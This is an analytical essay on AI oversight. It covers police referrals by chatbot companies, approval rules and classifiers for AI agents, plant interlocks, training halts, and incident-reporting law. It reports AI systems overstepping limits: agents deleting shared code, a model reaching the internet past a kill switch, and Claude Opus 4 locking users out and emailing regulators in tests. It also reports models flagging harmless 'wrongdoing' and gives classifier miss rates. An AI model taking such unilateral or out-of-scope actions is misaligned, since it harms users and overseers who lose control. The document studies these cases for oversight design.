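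According to *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. That is about 300 for every police referral over violence. Most of the difference probably comes from the evidence. An abusive image is itself proof of a crime, and software can often match it to a known image, whereas a violent message requires someone to predict what its author will do. US law also requires companies to report apparent child abuse material.

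The clearinghouse sorts reports of child exploitation before they reach the police. Even so, in 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that the volume of reports overwhelmed police, who struggled to tell which were urgent. A clearinghouse for threats of violence would leave police with the same problem, and the evidence in its reports would be weaker.

### What happens to the person reported

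A police visit can be dangerous, especially to someone in distress. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during a wellness check that a worried former partner had requested. Such deaths are rare, but even a peaceful visit can frighten a family or reveal to relatives what a user had told only a chatbot.

Two of OpenAI's referrals developed differently. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who, over two months of conversations, allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

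The other case, in Florida, comes from IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*. A 25-year-old man described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill a former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the police. When police visited her, she had kept screenshots of abusive and threatening messages, which gave them evidence that did not depend on anyone's reading of a chat history. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation.

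In both cases the investigators apparently received only the user's side of the conversation. The Brazilian lawyer objects to this, and an officer in Florida also noticed it. Without ChatGPT's replies, the police cannot tell whether a message answered a question, continued a story or followed encouragement from the chatbot. OpenAI's reviewers assess messages in context, and the police need the same context to check the reviewers' judgement.

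A referral also reaches the police without a judge's approval. OpenAI requires valid legal process before it gives governments user data, unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). Governments made 766 ordinary requests and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Over 200 referrals in a quarter therefore add substantially to what the police learn about users, and the company alone decides whether to make them.

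OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo points out that the company has not published how many led to charges, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. A safety report due in early 2027 may fill some of these gaps. To judge the threshold for referral, outsiders would need to know how many referrals the police found baseless, and how many attackers OpenAI had flagged beforehand but not referred.

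### Arguments for a lower threshold and for restraint

The employees who wanted to call the police in 2025 had the simplest argument for a lower threshold, which is that a mass shooting is much worse than an unnecessary police visit. Edelson makes a similar case against OpenAI, stressing that people, not only software, had reviewed the account months earlier. The firm has an interest in that conclusion because its clients are suing OpenAI.

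O'Leary's letter argues for caution because OpenAI must protect the privacy of hundreds of millions of people who do nothing wrong. Altman went further in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025) and argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that of conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for threats to life. OpenAI also has its own interest in protecting privacy, since people may use a chatbot less if they think it could lead to a police visit.

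Both arguments fit into one comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone if nobody intervenes, *e* the chance that a police report prevents the attack, *V* the harm from the attack and *F* the harm from an unneeded report. Reporting is better when

*p* × *e* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

A report, like a collision warning, protects people only if whoever receives it responds well, and *e* accounts for this. Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an unneeded report, and one in four reports about real attackers prevents the attack. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above about one in 2,500. In the illustration above, the chance was one in 1,000, so OpenAI should refer all 12,000 people a week.

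This supports a lower threshold only if *e* and *F* stay the same as reports increase, and they do not. If overloaded police give each report less attention, and only one in 20 reports about real attackers prevents an attack, the required chance rises to about one in 500 and the same 12,000 people fall below it. *F* also rises if users learn to keep their thoughts to themselves, because the chatbot can then no longer direct them to help. OpenAI could justify referring more than 15 cases a week, but only as many as the police can handle properly. The figures are invented, and no reviewer can distinguish a chance of one in 500 from one in 2,500 by reading messages.

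### A therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced this choice for much longer. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

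In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should find, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This duty, usually called the duty to warn, can require warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. The psychologist treating Tarasoff's killer had told the police, but this did not prevent her death. A company that refers a user to the police and assumes it has done enough could make the same mistake.

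The ruling does not require the danger to be imminent, so in that respect it is broader than OpenAI's threshold. A 1985 California law then narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's present criteria are broader than that law in one respect, since a user need not mention a target.

The comparison with a chatbot company is imperfect. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can arrange more treatment before breaking confidentiality. OpenAI's reviewers have an exact record of what the user wrote but usually know nothing else about the person. They also draw their cases from more than a billion users, while a therapist has dozens of patients.

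Justice William Clark dissented in *Tarasoff*, arguing that without confidentiality, dangerous people would avoid treatment or hold back during it, so violence would increase. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5%. One study of this kind is not conclusive, because the states may have differed in other ways, and the result may not apply to chatbots, which are not a treatment for violence. Still, it is a reason to take the silencing effect seriously, because it suggests that a rule can cause more deaths by discouraging people from speaking than it prevents through warnings.

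### Lawsuits over what OpenAI should have done

Families of Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries. Eight US state attorneys general sued in October 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, particularly for children. Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT helped users towards suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. The courts have yet to decide these claims.

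The states' complaints, as Tech Policy Press describes them, mainly concern what ChatGPT told its users. A court could rule against OpenAI on that ground without deciding when a company must call the police. Better replies would also help in the many cases that fall below any sensible threshold for calling the police.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The effect of any new duty would depend on which errors the law punished. If it punished companies only for attacks they failed to report, they would have good reason to report almost everyone, since a needless police visit harms the user rather than the company.

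## AI agents: which actions need approval and who is told

A chatbot can only reply to its users, so people at OpenAI had to decide whether to report a threat to the police. An AI agent could contact the police itself. It can also edit files, run programs and delete data, so its supervisor has many more outputs to approve, forbid or allow without review.

### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account. The model can use a tool only by writing a request that names the tool and gives the details, such as which file to open. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. This continues until the task is done or someone stops the agent.

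Every request passes through ordinary software before anything happens, so a product can check it at that point. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also set rules that always allow an action or always forbid it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another arrangement, which sorts actions into three tiers:

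- Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so these actions go ahead without a check. So do most actions that the user has put on an approved list.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control software keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes.
- All other actions, including commands, web requests and the use of outside services, go to a second AI model, called a classifier, which allows or blocks them.

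Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why a customer paid twice. The agent reads the payment log, fixes the billing program, tries to delete a database that looks like a duplicate, and drafts an apology to the customer.

| Action | What a mistake could do | Can someone undo it? | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment log | Mislead the agent | Nothing to undo | Run freely |
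| Edit the billing program | Charge customers wrongly once the program is in use | Yes, from the earlier version | Run freely, with a review before use |
| Delete the database | Destroy every customer's records | Only from a recent backup | Block, unless the user has named this database |
| Email the customer | Reveal private data or promise a refund | No, the shop can only send a correction | Ask, and show the text and the recipient |

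The edited program is a draft until someone puts it into use, like a spot report that the helicopter's copilot hasn't sent yet. Deletions and emails, however, take effect immediately.

A tool's name is not enough to determine which rule should apply to an action. Deleting a temporary file is harmless, and an email to the user's own address matters much less than one to a customer. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. In another example, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic's classifier therefore treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user authorizes it.

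Reading can also be dangerous when combined with other actions. An outsider may plant instructions in a web page to hijack the agent, and the agent may copy private data from a log into an email. Anthropic scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to suspicious text. An agent that can read almost anything should have less freedom to send messages.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives data on how people supervise agents in real work. It measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

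| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong.

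The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. People who distrust the agent may give up before their 750th session, so the experienced group may consist of people who trusted it from the start. Someone who approves everything automatically also gives the agent more chances to do unwanted work. Few interruptions seem to concern danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

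Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and the action is slow or reversible. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and an agent can delete a database in a second.

The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

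Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool requests from agents that its customers had built. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of requests came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The share with a person involved was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones.

These estimates are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not see what checks its customers applied afterwards. Nearly half of the requests came from software engineering, where mistakes are easier to reverse because people can restore earlier versions.

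If irreversible actions made up 0.8% of requests and occurred at random, a task of 100 requests would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster. A customer service agent may send irreversible messages all day, while a coding agent may go weeks without taking an irreversible action. A company choosing approval rules therefore needs the figure for its own agents.

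### Why frequent prompts weaken review

Claude Code users accept 93% of the approval requests they see. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the rate alone does not show that users are careless. But Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after approving many similar requests.

Attention is hard to sustain when almost every request is safe. Suppose a programmer receives 200 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each for ten seconds would take 33 minutes a day and find, on average, one dangerous request in a working week. Approving each after a one-second glance would take about three minutes, and on four days out of five there would be no dangerous request to miss. If only the most serious 2% of actions needed approval, and these included all the dangerous ones, the programmer would see four requests a day. One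 in 20 would be dangerous, so each would be worth reading.

*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes this kind of selective review for medication instructions that a language model writes for patients. Software compares each draft with the prescription data and checks how easy it is to read. If the dose contradicts the data, a warning is missing or the text is too difficult, the software sends the draft to a person, who must review it before release. Supervisors also track how often this happens to detect when the system is getting worse. The proposal includes no user tests, and its success depends on the software detecting the dangerous drafts.

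Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. It argues that such rules would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic above supports its argument, though not the removal of approval from the few actions that can do serious harm.

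### Letting another model approve

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's work, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

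| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

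Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action does. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. It is better only if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. If that wastes ten seconds, 780 needless blocks waste a little over two hours. Losing two hours is reasonable to avoid many small coding mistakes, but losing a live customer database does far more harm than a two-hour delay.

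In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high. It considers the mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off all approval requests, but arguably a step backwards for people who read each request carefully.

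The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations. A persuasive but mistaken explanation therefore cannot affect its decision, much as Strategic Air Command's separate sensor data protected its officers from NORAD's faulty messages. However, the classifier is not fully independent of the agent, because both are Claude models and may make the same mistakes.

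After a single block, the agent keeps working without consulting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and a person has to decide. If nobody is there to ask, the software ends the session. On the Dutch naval boats, by contrast, a critical action could go ahead when the time-to-veto ran out.

### A chemical plant where interlocks outrank the agent

A classifier that misses 17% of unwanted actions would be a poor last line of defence in a chemical plant. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested AI agents in a simulated plant with an independent layer of protection that the agents could not overrule. The plant turns isopropanol, an alcohol, into acetone and separates the product in a distillation column. Commands pass through four steps:

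1. Ordinary controllers adjust valves and heating to keep temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets.
2. The agent can change those targets within limits, reduce the feed, start a spare pump or operate some auxiliary equipment.
3. Eleven safety interlocks override both when a reading crosses a fixed limit. The agent cannot change the limits or bypass the interlocks.
4. The condition of the equipment determines what happens physically. An interlock can order a valve to open fully, but a damaged valve may not respond.

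Six of the interlocks shut the plant down. A shutdown protects people and equipment, but each one is assumed to cost $20,000. The agent's job is to correct a fault before a shutdown becomes necessary, so the shutdown, which is the more critical protection, does not depend on the agent. In the simulation the interlocks always receive true readings, even when the controllers' sensors are faulty, but in a real plant the interlocks' own sensors could also fail.

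The researchers created 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an agent, 18 ended in a shutdown. They then ran every scenario with four small language models and five ways of checking the agent's commands. In all five, software confirmed that a command was valid and within range. Four of them added a review by a second call to the same model, a 30-minute simulation of the consequences, a set of fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, or both the rules and a simulation. The researchers also tested one of the models, GPT-5 nano, in an earlier version that let it make a new decision every five minutes.

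| Shutdowns in 20 scenarios | No further check | Second model call | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every arrangement led to fewer shutdowns than having no agent, and most of the improvement came from the agent without any further check. Review by the same model was the least useful check and made the results worse in two rows. Vyas and Mercangöz note that the two calls to the model can make the same errors. The fixed rules helped Llama most, but this may be partly because the required forms and feedback guided the model towards a usable command. The researchers ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance.

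The agent sometimes did harm. When the drum that collects the distilled liquid was leaking, an agent without the simulation check lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The interlock shut the plant down about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. Without the interlock, the bad command could have caused an accident. With the simulation check, the agent reduced the feed and the plant kept running.

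The fixed rules also set different requirements for different types of action. Changing a target requires evidence from the trusted plant readings and certain procedural checks, while opening a valve to release pressure quickly also requires a recovery plan. In a separate test, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals designed to break them. Rules of this kind can reduce how often the interlocks have to act, but the interlocks are still needed.

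The researchers paused the plant while the agent decided, which is the experiment's biggest simplification. Decisions took between 8 seconds and nearly 7 minutes on average, depending on the model and the check. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant shut down about 7 minutes later. Detecting such a fault could take 2 of those minutes, so the slowest combination of model and check would have decided too late. Larger models might choose better commands, but a real plant would keep running while they decided.

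In four scenarios the condenser, which cools vapour back into liquid, lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within safe limits. The best choice was then to escalate the problem to a person. An agent without that option would have kept trying commands that could not work.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

Halting a model during its development costs less than halting most industrial plants. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk.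 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the company's first such pause over safety, and that its policy had already committed it to pausing at that level, so it had made part of the decision in advance.

A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* gives a different reason for the pause.

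A pause covers a whole programme and lasts for days, but OpenAI also built a system, described in its *Control Room*, for stopping a single job quickly. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job directly. Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the software refuses its next request for output from the model. The job stops within 35 seconds of the decision, and OpenAI is trying to make this immediate.

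Deciding whether to halt an AI agent can take much longer than halting it. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. The whole process could therefore take an hour, with the halt itself accounting for less than 1% of that time. Nearly all of this delay disappears when a monitor pauses a job directly.

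This procedure makes stopping the default when people are unsure. It follows Bainbridge's advice that a process should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. A needless halt wastes some computing time, but failing to halt could let a model attack other people's computers. If Control Room fails, model output also stops until the system is working again.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should document their safety evidence before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Together, these rules allow a job to be stopped on suspicion but require much stronger evidence to continue the training.

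A halt cannot undo what a model has already done, and an agent with internet access could do a lot in the 35 seconds a halt may take. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore combines halting with containment. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

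Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services. Halting an agent is harder to get right in those services. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's database may leave it unusable, so the customer needs a way to restore the old version as well as a way to stop the agent.

### Who needs to know about a halt

Telling someone about a job requires deciding who is affected, what happened and how much is certain, whereas stopping it requires only a suspicion and a job number. OpenAI treats incident response and disclosure as a separate part of its safety measures.

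Software can safely send the first report within the company. A false alert that pages three teams takes some of their time, and they can correct it among themselves. Reports to outsiders need more care because they may reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it, or wrongly accuse someone. In August, OpenAI told the public about its two-week pause after it had ended and promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in the following weeks.

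If an agent may have entered another company's computers, that company can't wait that long. It needs a warning at once so that it can change passwords and check for damage. The warning can be brief and uncertain, provided the uncertainty is clear. A regulator or the public can wait longer for a fuller account. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day after the September incident, called for common protocols for reporting incidents. Such protocols could specify who must receive which kind of report, so that a company does not have to work it out during an emergency.

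### When Claude Opus 4 contacted the authorities

At OpenAI, people decide what to tell outsiders, but an agent with an email account could make that decision itself. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which covers the model's tests and risks, described cases in which the model did this. When testers gave it access to a computer's command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions such as "take initiative", it frequently took drastic action. It locked users out of systems it could reach or sent evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, set in a fictional drug company, it emailed American regulators about falsified safety data from a clinical trial.

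The model locked users out as a protective response and emailed the authorities as an upward report, both without asking anyone. An administrator can usually restore access, though a mistaken lockout could still stop urgent work. Nobody can withdraw an accusation once a regulator or journalist has read it.

Anthropic wrote that earlier models had behaved similarly but less readily. It warned that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with instructions that invite bold action. The tests gave the model unusual freedom and unusual instructions, so they are evidence of what it could do, but not of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

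In November 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues placed models from several developers in staged cases of misconduct, in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* The rate of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. Telling the models to act morally raised the rate substantially. Making the tasks more complex lowered it, as did giving the models more obvious alternatives, such as extra tools and a detailed workflow.

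In October 2025, Anthropic used Petri, its automated tool for testing models, and found that some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The models had all the facts they needed and still misjudged them.

### Whether an agent should report outside

Developers have since set rules against unauthorized reports. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, once other options have run out. For now, however, it tells Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude can raise concerns in the conversation, suggest alternatives, refuse to continue or use a reporting channel that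 someone with the authority to do so has approved. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, likewise tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

The main argument against these rules is that the user may be the wrongdoer. If a manager is falsifying trial data, telling the manager that the data look false protects no patients, and if the agent refuses to help, the manager can do the work by hand. As agents take over office work, fewer employees will see the evidence, so an agent may be the only one besides the wrongdoer to see it. Agents that never report could also make a conspiracy easier, because a criminal would no longer need to trust human accomplices.

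However, an agent usually sees only the files and messages that its task requires. Apparent fraud may be a training exercise, a draft or someone else's investigation of fraud. A human employee can ask a colleague or wait a week, but an agent often can't do either. Anyone who can give an agent false documents could also use it to make an accusation. Agents handle so many tasks, and so few involve crimes, that most of their reports would probably be false, as with missile alarms.

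It may also be unclear who is responsible for a false report. When OpenAI refers a chatbot user to the police, its staff have reviewed the conversation and the company is responsible for the decision. If a customer's agent emails the police on its own, the customer, the developer and the person who wrote the instructions can each blame the others. Companies might also keep sensitive work away from agents that could report them, so the agents would encounter less of the misconduct they were meant to expose.

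The arguments against unauthorized reports are currently stronger, mainly because of the false alarms. But they apply less to a channel that an employer sets up and authorizes in advance, such as messages to its compliance office, where staff can check the facts before anyone outside hears an accusation. The channel would not help if the people who read the messages were involved in the wrongdoing. An employer could reduce that risk by sending copies to its board or an outside auditor, and by preventing the user whom the agent reports from switching the channel off.

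## Laws on AI: the power to stop a system and the duty to report

OpenAI decided for itself when to halt its models and whom to tell. Laws on AI now dictate part of that decision for companies. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop certain systems and that companies report serious harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, but not to halt a model after one. The fixed reporting deadlines in the three laws range from 24 hours to 15 days, which would be far too long for a protective response.

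### Stopping a high-risk system in Europe

Many of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage. The company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and an organization that uses it is the deployer.

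The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's current text on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
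- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not set a level of automation. A provider may therefore let a system act first and rely on a person to override it, if that is adequate for the risk.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd by camera, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The software can look for matches without this confirmation, but an output such as stopping someone in the street requires it. As with missile sensors, the second check adds less if both checks are prone to the same mistake, which is likely when two people compare the same blurred photographs of a lookalike. EU or national law can also lift the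 requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, where the check is deemed disproportionate under that law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may present an unacceptable risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) "without undue delay". After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

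The Act sets no deadline for suspending use of a system. A deployer does not need extra days, because it can stop using the system without anyone's agreement. But a hospital could spend a week debating whether it has "reason" to suspend without missing a fixed deadline.

### Reporting serious incidents

A deployer may have to suspend a system after a near miss, but the provider has to file an incident report only if harm has actually occurred. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

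Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it. In most cases, the provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

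A death therefore has a longer reporting deadline than a disrupted power grid. This may be because a report cannot help someone who has died, while a grid failure may still be spreading. The distinction is rough, though, since a system that has killed one patient may soon kill another. The two-day rule may also apply less often than it seems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that companies already covered by equivalent reporting rules, such as those in critical infrastructure, would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

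Providers may file an incomplete report and finish it later, as American robotaxi companies can after a crash. Providers must investigate and take corrective action without delay. They must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

### What applies in December 2026

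The main duties to oversee and suspend high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

The amendment cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management. Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

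The start date of Article 73 is less clear. The amendment did not change it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives it as 2 August 2026. But when negotiators reached their provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties facing delay.

The article probably has little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the main rules for classifying a system as high-risk start in December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, also contains an exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers new copies of an old design, so a company could buy one in 2029 and still be outside these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030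 in any case.

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

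### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
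- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm. The term covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes, such as a model's expert help with biological weapons or a cyberattack it carries out without meaningful human oversight.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

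The developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including in how it defines a critical safety incident. Developers in New York have only 72 hours to file an ordinary report with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

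In both states, three of the four kinds of incident are reportable only if someone has been harmed. A warning about stolen model weights would be most useful before the thieves use the model, but the theft becomes reportable only after a death or injury. The deception rule allows an earlier warning, but it is narrow. If nobody was harmed, an incident like the one behind OpenAI's second pause would count only if the model had deceived its developer and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

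California's legislature also passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

| Law | Event | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26 | A high-risk system may present an unacceptable risk | Deployer tells the provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay, and the deployer must suspend use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
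| EU, Article 26 | Serious incident | Deployer tells the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 73 | Disrupted critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Provider tells the authority | 2 days | Formally August 2026 |
| EU, Article 73 | Death | Provider tells the authority | 10 days | Formally August 2026 |
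| EU, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | Provider tells the authority | 15 days | Formally August 2026 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incident with one of the most capable models | Provider tells the AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
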